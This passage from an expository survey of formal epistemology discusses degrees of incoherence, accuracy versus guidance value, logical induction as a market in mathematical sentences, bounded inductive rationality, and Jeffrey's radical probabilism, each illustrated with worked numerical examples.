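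Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, respond to Savage's problem by proposing degrees of incoherence as a guide for uncertainty about logic and mathematics. But if only logically possible cases count, the only coherent credences about a remote digit of pi are the perfectly accurate ones, so a person's degree of incoherence, measured by the Brier score, is just their inaccuracy. If the digit is a 7, this is 0.90 for someone with a credence of 1/10 in each digit, 2 for someone who is certain of "3", and 0 for someone who guessed "7" at random and became certain of it. The measure is therefore of little use as a guide for someone who can't compute the digit.

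If we instead count the cases the person has left open, the credences of 1/10 are coherent. But then thinking can raise someone's degree of incoherence. In the example of the number on the card, Emma's credences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 start with a degree of 0, which rises to 0.02 when she notices that C is "A or B", and to about 0.053 when she also notices that A and B are incompatible. Her credences haven't changed, but she now knows enough to improve them. The degree therefore makes sense as a measure of how much she could gain from what she has already worked out, but not of how well she has been thinking.

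### A coin with a known chance

Even if a move towards coherence is certain to improve accuracy, another move may be better. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, discusses an example that Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson used to raise a worry about Joyce's accuracy argument. Joshua has a credence of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. He knows that its objective chance of landing heads is 0.2. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, but his evidence supports 0.2 and 0.8.

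Suppose Joshua has to choose between two options. The cautious one gives him 3 units of utility if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails. With the bold one, he loses 1 unit if the coin lands heads and gains 6 if it lands tails. Given the known chances of 0.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails, the cautious option is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8 on average and the bold one is worth 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 6 = 4.6, so he should choose the bold one.

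Joshua's choice depends on which credence he consults. The bold option looks better to anyone whose credence in heads is below 1/3 or whose credence in tails is above 2/3. Joshua therefore makes the bold choice if he consults his credence of 0.2 in heads, and the cautious one if he consults his credence of 0.2 in tails. Konek adds the expected results of the two choices to judge the pair of credences as a whole. The table shows both of Joshua's paths, with sure loss as a share of the total payout and averages based on the known chances.

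| Credences in heads and tails | Sure loss | Average Brier score | Average result, using credence in heads | Average result, using credence in tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.545 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Moving towards (0.5, 0.5) removes the sure loss, but it also raises Joshua's credence in heads above 1/3, so that credence no longer leads him to the good choice. His credence in tails never gets high enough to make up for this. Moving towards (0.2, 0.8) removes the sure loss just as quickly, leaves his good credence in heads unchanged and eventually corrects his bad credence in tails. This is not certain to make him more accurate, because his Brier score at (0.2, 0.8) is 1.28 if the coin lands heads, but he knows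 that heads is unlikely.

Joyce replied to the example that he had never recommended moving to (0.5, 0.5). Someone who says that northern Manitoba has better weather than Vostok in Antarctica is not recommending Manitoba's climate. The existence of more accurate rivals shows that something is wrong with Joshua's credences, and he should look at his evidence to find out what to believe. De Bona and Staffel can agree. Staffel suggests the direct path only for people with no information that favours another one, and she says that her theory evaluates credences and does not tell people how to revise them.

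Konek concludes, more strongly, that vulnerability to Dutch books is a poor measure of the practical value of credences. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be coherent, and so equally safe from Dutch books, but the forecaster will make much better decisions. In Joshua's case, credences of 0.2 and 0.794 allow a small sure loss that credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would not. Yet judged by the known chances, the incoherent pair leads to choices that are at least as good in every yes-or-no decision about the coin, and better in some.

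Part of this depends on the assumption that Joshua consults one credence and ignores the other. Under Hedden's rule, he would weight each outcome by his credence in it. The cautious option would come to 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.4 and the bold one to 0.2 × (−1) + 0.2 × 6 = 1.0, so he would be cautious from the start. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) would then leave his decision unchanged rather than worsen it, while moving to (0.2, 0.8) would raise his average result from 3.8 to 4.6. Konek's conclusion still holds, since Joshua could eliminate his entire sure loss without improving this decision.

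### Measuring how well credences guide action

Konek's repair replaces sure loss with what he calls guidance value, which he measures by the average loss over the yes-or-no decisions a person might face. By Schervish's theorem, this average is a strictly proper scoring rule, so for any incoherent credences, some coherent credences are certain to guide action better on average.

The repair creates a new difficulty, because accuracy and guidance value may now call for different scoring rules. Konek asks whether a single small move can improve a person's score by both rules, whatever the truth is. Suppose someone has a credence of x in a claim and y in its negation, with x + y above 1. For each unit they take off x, let k be the amount they take off y. If a rule gives a decision threshold q the weight m(q), the move is certain to improve their score by that rule when

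(1 − x) m(x) ÷ [y m(y)] < k < x m(x) ÷ [(1 − y) m(y)]

The lower limit ensures an improvement if the claim is true, and the upper limit ensures one if it is false. With credences of 0.9 and 0.2, three well-known rules give different ranges. (The spherical rule gives a credence x in a truth the penalty 1 − x ÷ √(x² + (1 − x)²).)

| Scoring rule | For each 0.01 taken off the 0.9, take off the 0.2 |
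|---|---|
| Logarithmic | between 0.0089 and 0.0200 |
| Brier | between 0.0050 and 0.0113 |
| Spherical | between 0.0038 and 0.0085 |

The Brier range overlaps both the logarithmic and spherical ranges, so a person who measures accuracy with the Brier score and guidance value with the logarithmic rule can improve both with one move. The logarithmic and spherical ranges do not overlap, so for someone who uses those two rules, any small move that is certain to improve accuracy might worsen guidance value, and vice versa.

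Konek therefore needs to assume that the two rules are similar enough for their ranges to overlap, which he calls the Similarity Postulate. He admits that he has no proper defence of it, and his proof covers only a claim and its negation. The guidance rule also changes with the decisions a person expects, so the postulate might hold for someone at one time and fail at another. If Levinstein is right that accuracy gets its value from practical success, the same rule measures both and the difficulty disappears. It remains a problem for people who think accuracy is valuable in its own right.

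### Can luck reverse the ranking?

In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic accepts the pragmatic case for approximating coherence but objects to the accuracy case. Babic argues that if one person is less incoherent than another and both respond properly to the same new evidence, the ranking should not depend on what that evidence is, since otherwise we would be judging people's rationality by their luck.

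In Babic's example, two people have opinions about the unknown chance t that a coin will land tails. A curve over the possible values of t represents each person's opinions, and a coherent person's curve has an area of 1 under it. Person A's curve is 1/(1 − t), and person B's is 1/√(t(1 − t)). Each then sees the result of one toss and multiplies their curve by t if it was tails or by 1 − t if it was heads.

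| | Area under A's curve | Area under B's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | infinite | 3.14 |
| After tails | infinite | 1.57 |
| After heads | 1 | 1.57 |

B is less incoherent than A before the toss and after tails, but after heads A is perfectly coherent and B is not.

The reversal occurs only because Babic leaves out the rescaling that people who update in this way normally do afterwards, so that the area under the curve is 1. Without rescaling, even a coherent person with a flat curve of area 1 would end up with an area of 1/2 after any toss. If A and B both rescale, B is coherent after either result, A is coherent only after heads, and the ranking never reverses. Babic replies that rescaling would erase the incoherence the theory is supposed to measure. That is a fair point about this kind of incoherence, but it suggests that learning can repair incoherence, not that luck makes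 the measure unfair.

I also suspect that rankings should sometimes depend on the evidence. Suppose a person's only conflicting opinions are about what will happen if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, they can drop those opinions, which removes the conflict. They were lucky, but it would be odd to insist that they are still as incoherent as before. De Bona and Staffel propose a different rule for updating incoherent credences, under which the person's plans for updating should not add to their possible sure loss.

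### When better methods are less coherent

So far we have taken a person's credences as given and asked how to improve them. Thorstad, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, looks instead at the methods people use to form judgements and make decisions. He argues that bounded reasoners often have to choose between methods that are likely to be accurate and methods that are likely to be coherent, for two main reasons.

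One is that coherence trades off against complexity. Suppose someone wants to buy a car and cares most about price, then about safety. The simplest method is to buy the cheapest car and look at safety only to break ties. This is perfectly consistent but rather silly, since the buyer would give up a great deal of safety to save a dollar. A better method is to ignore price differences under $1,000 and let safety decide those cases. But suppose the choice is between these three cars:

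| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

The buyer now prefers A to B and B to C, because the cars in each pair are close in price and the first is safer. They also prefer C to A, because C is $1,200 cheaper, so their preferences form a cycle.

The same thing can happen with judgements. To decide which of two cities is larger, someone might go through a list of clues, such as whether each city has an airport, and stop at the first clue that favours one of them. To avoid relying on a single clue, they could continue until one city is two clues ahead. This will often be more accurate, but Thorstad constructs an example in which the method ranks city A above B, B above C, and C above A. He also points out that simpler animals show fewer inconsistencies than people do, and that nobody has credibly documented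 any in plants.

The other tradeoff is between coherence and variety. No simple method works well everywhere, so people do better with several, but different methods can give different answers to the same question. Thorstad imagines a shopper who carefully compares muesli and granola, chooses the muesli, and then buys it every week out of habit. Over time the muesli boxes shrink and their price goes up. One week the shopper buys the muesli even though the granola is ten cents cheaper than usual. The next week, with nothing else changed, they reconsider and buy the granola at its normal price. Someone who always bought the better-quality cereal would never reverse their choice like this, but would still be buying the muesli long after it had become a bad deal.

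Thorstad turns this into an example about belief by having the shopper buy cereal for Aunt Edna and judge each week which one she would prefer. One week the shopper relies on memory and judges that she would prefer the muesli. A week later they think it through and judge that she would prefer the granola, although they believe that her preference has not changed.

Thorstad accepts De Bona and Staffel's theorems and says that they do not conflict with a tradeoff between accuracy and coherence. The theorems compare sets of credences, whereas the tradeoff arises between methods of producing them. A person may have to change their methods to get more coherent credences, and the change may reduce accuracy by more than the added coherence increases it. He does not measure how accurate the methods are, so his case for the tradeoff depends on how plausible the examples are.

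He thinks these tradeoffs leave defenders of coherence with an awkward choice. They can say that bounded reasoners should be as coherent as possible, no matter what they must give up for it, but then it is hard to see why anyone should want to be rational in that sense. They can say that coherence is a separate kind of rationality, which may conflict with what people ought to do all things considered. Or they can treat coherence as one consideration among several, but then they need to explain how much weight it has.

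Defenders have some good replies. Staffel allows that people may have better uses for their mental energy than pursuing coherence. In the cereal examples, the shopper changes their mind from one week to the next, while coherence concerns the credences a person has at one time. Thorstad says that the shopper has no new evidence or tastes, but a bounded reasoner can also learn by thinking, and someone who thinks again about Edna and drops an old judgement seems to have done so.

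The judgements about cities are harder to explain away, because a person can hold all three at once. A defender can recommend keeping the method and repairing its results. If no two cities are the same size, either one or two of the three judgements must be true. Someone who is certain of all three has a Brier score of 2 if one is true and 1 if two are. Lowering each credence to 2/3 reduces these scores to 1 and 0.67. The person's credences are then coherent, and more accurate in either case, without a return to the cruder method.

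Repairing a circle takes little effort once the person has noticed it, but finding all the circles may take a lot, since a hundred cities form 161,700 groups of three. A defender can in principle measure the value of coherence here, because repairing one such circle is certain to improve the Brier score by at least 1/3, and the person can weigh that gain against the effort of checking. But the person doesn't know how many circles there are before looking, so they have to estimate whether the search is worthwhile.

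## Logical induction: a market in mathematical sentences

Nobody can find all the conflicts among their credences at once, but someone who keeps thinking could aim not to make the same kind of mistake forever. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) turned this aim into a precise criterion for credences about logic and mathematics. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices in a market that opens every day, and require that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. They also describe a computer program that meets this requirement.

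### Theorems, prices and traders

A *deductive process* gradually proves theorems. On day n it outputs a finite list of all the theorems it has proved so far. For example, the list could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

Each day the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence in the language, including sentences that the process may never settle. A price of 0.75 is both a credence of 0.75 and an offer to buy or sell, at that price, any number of shares that are worth 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Publishing prices separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. For instance, most people cannot tell at a glance whether a long row of ones adds up to an even number, though they could find out by counting.

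A *trader* is a program that writes out a trading strategy for each day, for example "sell a number of shares of A equal to the amount by which A's price exceeds B's". It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n is at most some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³ steps. Traders therefore get more time each day, but not enough for a computation whose running time grows exponentially with n.

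The strategy must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices causes only a tiny change in the order. A trader may not, for instance, buy one share whenever the price is below 0.5 and sell one otherwise. Such a trader would never stay out of the market, whatever the price, and the program of Garrabrant and colleagues works by finding prices at which traders do stay out. (Continuity also helps with sentences that refer to their own prices.)

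### What counts as exploitation

To value shares in unsettled sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every *world* that is still open. A world makes each sentence true or false. It is open on day n if it makes every theorem published by then true and respects the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". Many open worlds are mathematically impossible, like some of the personally possible worlds of Hacking and Pettigrew. The process rules out more worlds as it proves more theorems.

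In each open world, a trader's net worth is its cash, plus 1 for every share it holds in a true sentence, minus 1 for every share it has sold in one. The trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds open on those days, is bounded below but not above. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 0.50 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. The sentence is false in some open worlds until the process proves it, so until then the trader might lose everything it has paid. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's worst possible loss is 4.50, on day 9. From day 10, every share is worth 1 in every open world, so the trader's net worth on day n is 0.50 × n and grows without limit.

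This criterion weakens the Dutch book condition. Suppose a sentence and its negation both have a price of 0.6, like rain and no rain in the earlier example. A trader who sells one share of each gains 0.20 in every open world. By the original Dutch book argument, one such day shows that the reasoner is irrational. By the new criterion, it depends on how often this happens. If it happens on infinitely many days, the trader can repeat the sale each time and its gains have no limit. If it happens on a million days and never again, the gains stop at 200,000 and the trader has not exploited the market. (To keep the strategy continuous, the trader can sell nothing while the prices add up to 1.1 or less, a full share of each once they add up to 1.2, and a proportionate fraction in between.)

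A trader can profit even if its shares never pay out. Suppose the process proves "A or B", but the axioms settle neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 0.20 and ten of B at 0.30, for 5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, these shares are worth at least 10 in every open world. The trader's profit counts immediately, whereas the bookie who bought tickets on both sides of P versus NP for 0.60 had to wait for someone to settle the question before making any money. So the criterion, like the accuracy argument, rules out prices for a sentence and its negation that stay well below 1 in total, even if nobody ever settles the sentence.

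The criterion is stricter than a ban on Dutch books in one respect, because it also rules out unlimited gains that are possible but not guaranteed. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute some sentence, and its price falls towards 0. A trader can buy one share when the price drops below 1/2, another when it drops below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It never spends more than 1 in total, but in the open worlds where the sentence is true, its holdings are eventually worth more than any given amount. The price of such a sentence therefore cannot tend to 0 or, by a similar argument, to 1, even though a credence of 0 in it could be coherent.

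### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

There are infinitely many efficient traders, so the program cannot handle them one by one. Garrabrant and colleagues start with a single trader. The program can read this trader's strategy for the day before it sets the prices.

Suppose one trader buys 0.8 − p shares of a sentence when the price is p (a negative number means it sells), and another buys 2 × (0.5 − p). Together they buy 1.8 − 3p shares. This total is zero at a price of 0.6, where the first trader buys the 0.2 shares that the second sells. If the program sets the price at 0.6, the two traders together can neither gain nor lose. The price is also a weighted average of their opinions, 0.8 and 0.5.

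With many sentences, the program needs a list of prices at which the trader cannot profit. A rule for adjusting prices shows that such a list exists. The rule raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, but keeps every price between 0 and 1. The trader's strategy is continuous, so the rule is too, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that cost 1 and sells only sentences that cost 0, so it cannot profit. The program searches for prices close enough to these to limit the trader's gain on day n to 1/2ⁿ, which keeps its total gain over all days below 1.

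The last step is to combine all the efficient traders into one. The program can list them by pairing every computer program with every polynomial time limit. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could lose more than the remaining budget in some open world. Nobody knows in advance what budget a successful trader might need, so the combined trader includes a copy of each trader k with each whole-number budget b, and divides that copy's trades by 2^(k+b). Together, the copies can never lose more than 2.

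Suppose some efficient trader exploited the market. Its possible losses would be limited, so a large enough budget would never restrict its trades, and the copy with that budget would have unlimited possible gains. Those gains would still be unlimited after being divided by a fixed number, and the other copies together could lose at most 2, so the combined trader's possible gains would also be unlimited. But the program chose its prices so that the combined trader always gains less than 1. Therefore, no efficient trader can exploit the market.

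### What follows from the criterion

Most of the consequences have the same kind of proof: if the prices lacked some property, a particular trader could exploit them.

The price of every sentence therefore converges to a limit. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy a share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high, gaining at least 0.20 per cycle and never risking more than 0.40. A trader that bought 10 shares in one cycle, 100 in the next, 1,000 in the one after, and so on would also profit every time, but this would not count as exploitation because its possible losses would have no limit.

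The limiting prices are coherent, and every theorem has a limiting price of 1. Like the credences that Mercier and colleagues constructed, these prices are computable in the limit. They violate Gaifman's condition about infinity. If a generalisation is true but unprovable, and each of its instances is provable, the price of any finite conjunction of instances tends to 1, while the price of the generalisation tends to something lower.

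A much cruder program could also be coherent in the limit, so the more impressive results concern how soon an inductor recognises a pattern. Some computer programs output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although the axioms do not prove this in general. For such a program, each sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program, but the run might take longer than the age of the universe. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1, however long the runs take. If this price instead fell below 0.99 again and again, a trader could make unlimited gains by buying a share at that price, waiting for the proof and repeating the process. The same result holds for every list of theorems that an efficient program can write out. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures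 after checking enough of them, long before he could prove the later ones.

An inductor learns logical relations between unsettled sentences in the same way. For each n, exactly one of "the output on n is 0", "the output on n is 1" and "the output on n is 2" is true. For large n, the prices of these three sentences on day n add up to nearly 1, even if the prices don't indicate which sentence is true. This is a form of approximate coherence before the limit, but it covers only relations that an efficient program can list.

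Some series of sentences have no pattern that the inductor can learn. Suppose each sentence in a series states that a particular digit of pi is a 7, and the digits are too remote for anyone to compute in time. If no efficient method of selecting sentences, including methods that use the prices, finds a group in which the proportion of truths differs from 1/10, then the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1/10. The inductor's prices for Savage's remote digits therefore eventually match the probability most people would give. Each sentence's price later moves to 0 or 1 as the deductive process proves or disproves it.

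Inductors are also calibrated, in a limited sense. Take an efficient list of sentences that the axioms settle, and suppose that infinitely many of them have a price between 0.79 and 0.81 on their day. If the proportion of truths among these converges, it converges to a number between 0.79 and 0.81. If it does not converge, it keeps returning to that range or arbitrarily close to it. In the second case, the proportion can at times be far from the prices even when the prices are sensible. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and an unpredictable digit of pi determines whether all the sentences in a block are true or all are false. A price of 0.5 is sensible for each sentence. But if the sentences in the block of 1,000 turn out to be true, at least 90% of the sentences up to the end of that block are true.

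Lastly, an inductor for Peano arithmetic becomes confident that proofs of bounded length yield no contradiction, without proving the axioms consistent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the day-n price of "no proof of at most f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction" tends to 1. The price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" has a limit strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms neither prove nor refute it.

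### What the criterion does not give

Changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could set every price to 0 on day 23 and still have a logical inductor. The same is true for the first trillion days. The criterion therefore does not restrict the credences someone has today.

"Logical Induction" gives a program whose prices are not coherent on any day. Each day it sets a price of 0 for all but finitely many sentences, so some long sentences and their negations both have a price of 0. A bookie could buy a share in such a sentence and a share in its negation for nothing and be sure of collecting 1. No efficient trader can keep doing this forever, because the program eventually takes each trader's orders into account when it sets prices.

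No algorithm can calculate in general how long learning will take, either. Suppose one could calculate, for any sentence and any level below 1, such as 0.99, a day after which the price must stay above that level if the sentence is a theorem. Anyone could then test whether a sentence is a theorem by searching in parallel for a proof and for a day, after the one calculated for some level, on which the price is not above that level. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that is not a theorem has a limit below 1. But no algorithm can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so the supposed algorithm cannot exist.

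The proof that the program works implies a bound on certain mistakes, but not a useful one. The trader who sells a sentence and its negation at 0.6 each never risks a loss, so all its copies trade freely, and together they make 1/2ᵏ of its full trades. Since the combined trader gains less than 1 and the other copies lose at most 2, the trader's full gains cannot exceed 3 × 2ᵏ. It gains 0.20 on each bad day, so there can be up to 15 × 2ᵏ bad days after it joins the market. If the trader is number 100 on the list, this is about 2 × 10³¹ days, and they could come at any time.

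Many statistical methods also come with guarantees only in the limit, but Mercier and colleagues reject the comparison with their own credences. Statisticians trust such methods with finite data because they know roughly how fast the error shrinks, and nothing similar is available for credences that are merely computable in the limit. The same problem applies to logical inductors, although the results about timely learning establish more than convergence in the limit. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists two related gaps in the theory, which sets no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no effective estimates of how much computation a task needs.

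Garrabrant and colleagues describe their program as impractical. It searches through lists of prices by brute force and checks each list against every combination of truth values for the sentences on which the traders bet. It also has no method for choosing what to reason about, so it doesn't resolve Savage's question about whether a computation is worth the resources it uses. In a shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues add that the way the program revises its credences is not very transparent, and they leave open whether there are principled rules for the individual steps.

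### From unexploitability to rationality

Garrabrant and colleagues argue that unexploitable prices are a mark of good reasoning. If an efficient method can spot a pattern in logic, but the prices never come to reflect that pattern, a trader can use the method to exploit them. An unexploitable reasoner must therefore learn every pattern that an efficient method can spot.

As advice about money, though, the argument is weak. No real reasoner offers to trade unlimited shares in every mathematical sentence, every day, forever. The criterion allows any finite loss, so someone could lose a fortune on the first day and still satisfy it. It also rules out some losses that nobody would notice. Suppose that on day n the prices of a sentence and its negation are equal and add up to 1 + 1/n. A trader who sells one share of each gains 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the trader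 exploits these prices. Yet after a trillion days, which is more than two billion years, the trader has gained only about 28. Some of the traders' profits also never become cash. If nobody ever settles A or B in the earlier example, the reasoner who sold the shares for 5 keeps the 5.

Treating the traders as tests is more plausible. In the program they are subroutines that help to set the prices, and a profitable trader represents a regularity that the reasoner could have used but keeps overlooking. Like the reply that a Dutch book only reveals a conflict among a person's opinions, this interpretation needs no real bookmakers. However, the fault that a profitable trader reveals is that the credences are less accurate than they could easily be, which is the concern of the accuracy argument.

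A little algebra shows how close the two concerns are. Suppose a trader buys certain numbers of shares (negative for sales), and the reasoner responds by adding h times the number bought to each price. Whatever the truth is, the reasoner's Brier score falls by

2h × (the trader's gain) − h² × (the sum of the squares of the numbers of shares)

For the trader who sells one share of each at 0.6, setting h to 0.1 gives the same improvement of 0.02 as in the rain example. A reasoner who makes this mistake on infinitely many days therefore passes up an unlimited amount of accuracy. If the prices on day n instead add up to 1 + 1/n, the largest improvement in accuracy the reasoner could be certain of that day is 1/(2n²), and over all days these improvements add up to only about 0.82. A criterion that forbade only unlimited losses of accuracy would therefore allow these prices, even though a trader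 can exploit them.

Garrabrant and colleagues also defend the criterion by showing how much follows from it. They collected seventeen properties that people might want in reasoning about logic, many of them from earlier writers. They designed the criterion to secure two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation in practice, and proved that ten others follow. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something important about learning in the long run, but the criterion does not help us judge a particular credence. It applies to methods that could run forever, so a person with a finite lifespan neither satisfies nor violates it.

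The choice of polynomial time is also somewhat arbitrary. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a stricter limit on the traders would produce "dumber" inductors that run faster, and the argument doesn't show which limit is the rational one. Their program also needs more computing time than any trader on its list, because it runs more and more of them each day, yet it is protected only from bookies with less computing power than it has.

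### Choosing as well as believing

A logical inductor sets prices but makes no decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, say that it can't be extended to decisions just by choosing the action with the highest expected utility at those prices, because it is hard to judge what would happen if the agent acted differently. If the prices make a good action look bad, the agent never takes it, and no trader profits by correcting the mistake. Choosing at random now and then would solve the problem, but they find it implausible that rationality requires this.

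Instead, they propose a criterion for an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. It never finds out what the other options would have paid. In place of traders there are *hypotheses*, which are efficient programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* has to meet two conditions:

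- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many occasions, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between a sure payment that varies and a remote binary digit of pi, which pays 1 or 0. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Its promises are always met, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the sure payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, they pay 0.5 on average, so tests cannot discredit this hypothesis either, and the estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument works for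 any other amount below 0.5. Since the estimates cannot stay above the rewards, the agent must earn the larger of 0.5 and the sure payment on average. It can do this only by taking the digit when the sure payment is below 0.5 and the sure payment when it is above 0.5, with ever rarer exceptions.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the agent's option, pays its bid and keeps the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n, which gives it further chances but shrinks each round. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses have, and under mild conditions no agent can meet the criterion within the hypotheses' own time limit.

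The pragmatic argument for this criterion is more direct, because it concerns rewards in decisions that the agent actually faces. If an efficient program can always identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, the agent earns at least that much on average in the long run. So if the agent can always walk away, no one can drain its money indefinitely. As with logical induction, the guarantee does not cover any finite period. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that neither their theory nor any other can determine what odds to accept on a mathematical conjecture.

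The criterion also allows two of these agents to learn to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. In each round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The agents can also settle close to any other pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee alone.

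Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using logical induction in games between programs that can read each other's code. Some such programs cooperate only if they can prove that their opponent will. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to "my opponent will cooperate" and revise it while the search for a proof continues.

Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version of their criterion would imply the kinds of coherence that logical inductors have. Their agents only have to make choices and estimate rewards, so an agent could meet the current criterion without assigning a credence to any mathematical sentence.

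## Radical probabilism: changing beliefs without learning a certain fact

Someone is about to examine a piece of cloth by candlelight. They know that it is either green or blue and either wool or cotton, and they start with these credences:

| | Wool | Cotton |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Blue | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A person looks at a piece of cloth in poor light. It looks greenish, and their credence that it is green rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Conditionalization covers people who learn a fact with certainty, but it is hard to say which fact this person has learned. They haven't learned that the cloth is green, because they still have a credence of 0.3 that it is blue. Richard Jeffrey used a case like this to argue that experience can change credences without first making anyone certain of anything.

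Thinking can also change beliefs. Suppose a mathematician with a credence of 0.5 in a conjecture works on it for an hour. They find neither a proof nor a counterexample, but one approach looks promising, and their credence rises to 0.6.

Jeffrey's radical probabilism allows both changes. It requires a person's beliefs to be coherent at each moment, but lets them change without the person becoming certain of anything new. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey still calls himself a Bayesian, though he notes that Clark Glymour and others define the word in a way that excludes him.

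### Two arguments that need a list of evidence

David Lewis devised the best-known betting argument for conditionalization. Suppose the person will take the cloth outside tomorrow, where daylight will settle its colour. Their credence in wool given green is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, but they plan to adopt a credence of only 0.7 in wool if the cloth turns out to be green. A bookie who knows this plan can offer three bets:

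- Today, the bookie sells them a ticket for 0.80 that pays 1 if the cloth is wool. If it turns out to be blue, the bookie cancels the bet and refunds the price.
- Also today, the bookie sells them a ticket for 0.05 that pays 0.10 if the cloth is green.
- Tomorrow, if the cloth is green, the bookie buys back the ticket on wool for 0.70.

The person finds each bet fair when they accept it, but they lose 0.05 whether the cloth is green or blue. If it is green, they lose 0.10 on the wool ticket and gain 0.05 on the second ticket. If it is blue, they lose the 0.05 they paid for the second ticket. A set of bets like this, spread over time, is called a Dutch strategy.

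In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) argue from accuracy instead. They ask which plan has the lowest expected penalty, calculated from the person's present credences. For someone whose credence in wool given green cloth is 0.8, adopting 0.8 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.16 if the cloth is green, and adopting 0.7 has one of 0.17. Under every strictly proper rule, the person's own conditional credence has a lower expected penalty than any other number.

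Both arguments are about plans. De Bona and Staffel point out that a bookie who doesn't know the plan cannot construct the bets, and that someone who plans to conditionalize but then fails to is also safe from them. To reach a norm about what people should do tomorrow, we need a further premise, for instance that they should carry out their plans unless something unforeseen happens.

Both arguments also assume that the person will learn exactly one item from a list of possible evidence that is fixed in advance. In daylight, the list is "green" and "blue". In candlelight, there is no obvious list, and the mathematician can't list every consideration that might occur to them in an hour, let alone plan a response to each.

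A defender of conditionalization can reply that the person by candlelight does learn something for certain, namely how the cloth looked. Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020) presents this dispute as a dialogue. The defender suggests that the person is certain of the experience, then of the light reaching the eye, then of the signals leaving the retina. The character representing Jeffrey answers that the person knows none of these in detail and that every stage is noisy. The person can be certain of having had *some* experience, but that doesn't explain a credence of 0.7. The defender's reply works better for a machine, which could be certain of the message it received from its camera but uncertain about what caused it. The reply doesn't apply to the mathematician, who received no message.

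### Jeffrey's rule

Once the person's credence in green has moved to 0.7, what should happen to their other credences? Jeffrey's rule says that if the credence in E moves to q,

new credence in A = q × (old credence in A given E) + (1 − q) × (old credence in A given not-E)

The person's credence in wool therefore becomes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74. The rule multiplies both credences in the green row by 1.4, giving 0.56 and 0.14, and both in the blue row by 0.6, giving 0.18 and 0.12. If q is 1, the rule reduces to conditionalization.

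The rule assumes *rigidity*, meaning that the experience leaves credences conditional on the colour unchanged. Before the glimpse, the person had a credence of 0.8 in wool given green, and they still have it afterwards. The assumption is reasonable if the candle revealed only something about the colour. If it also revealed a woolly texture, the rule would give the wrong answer.

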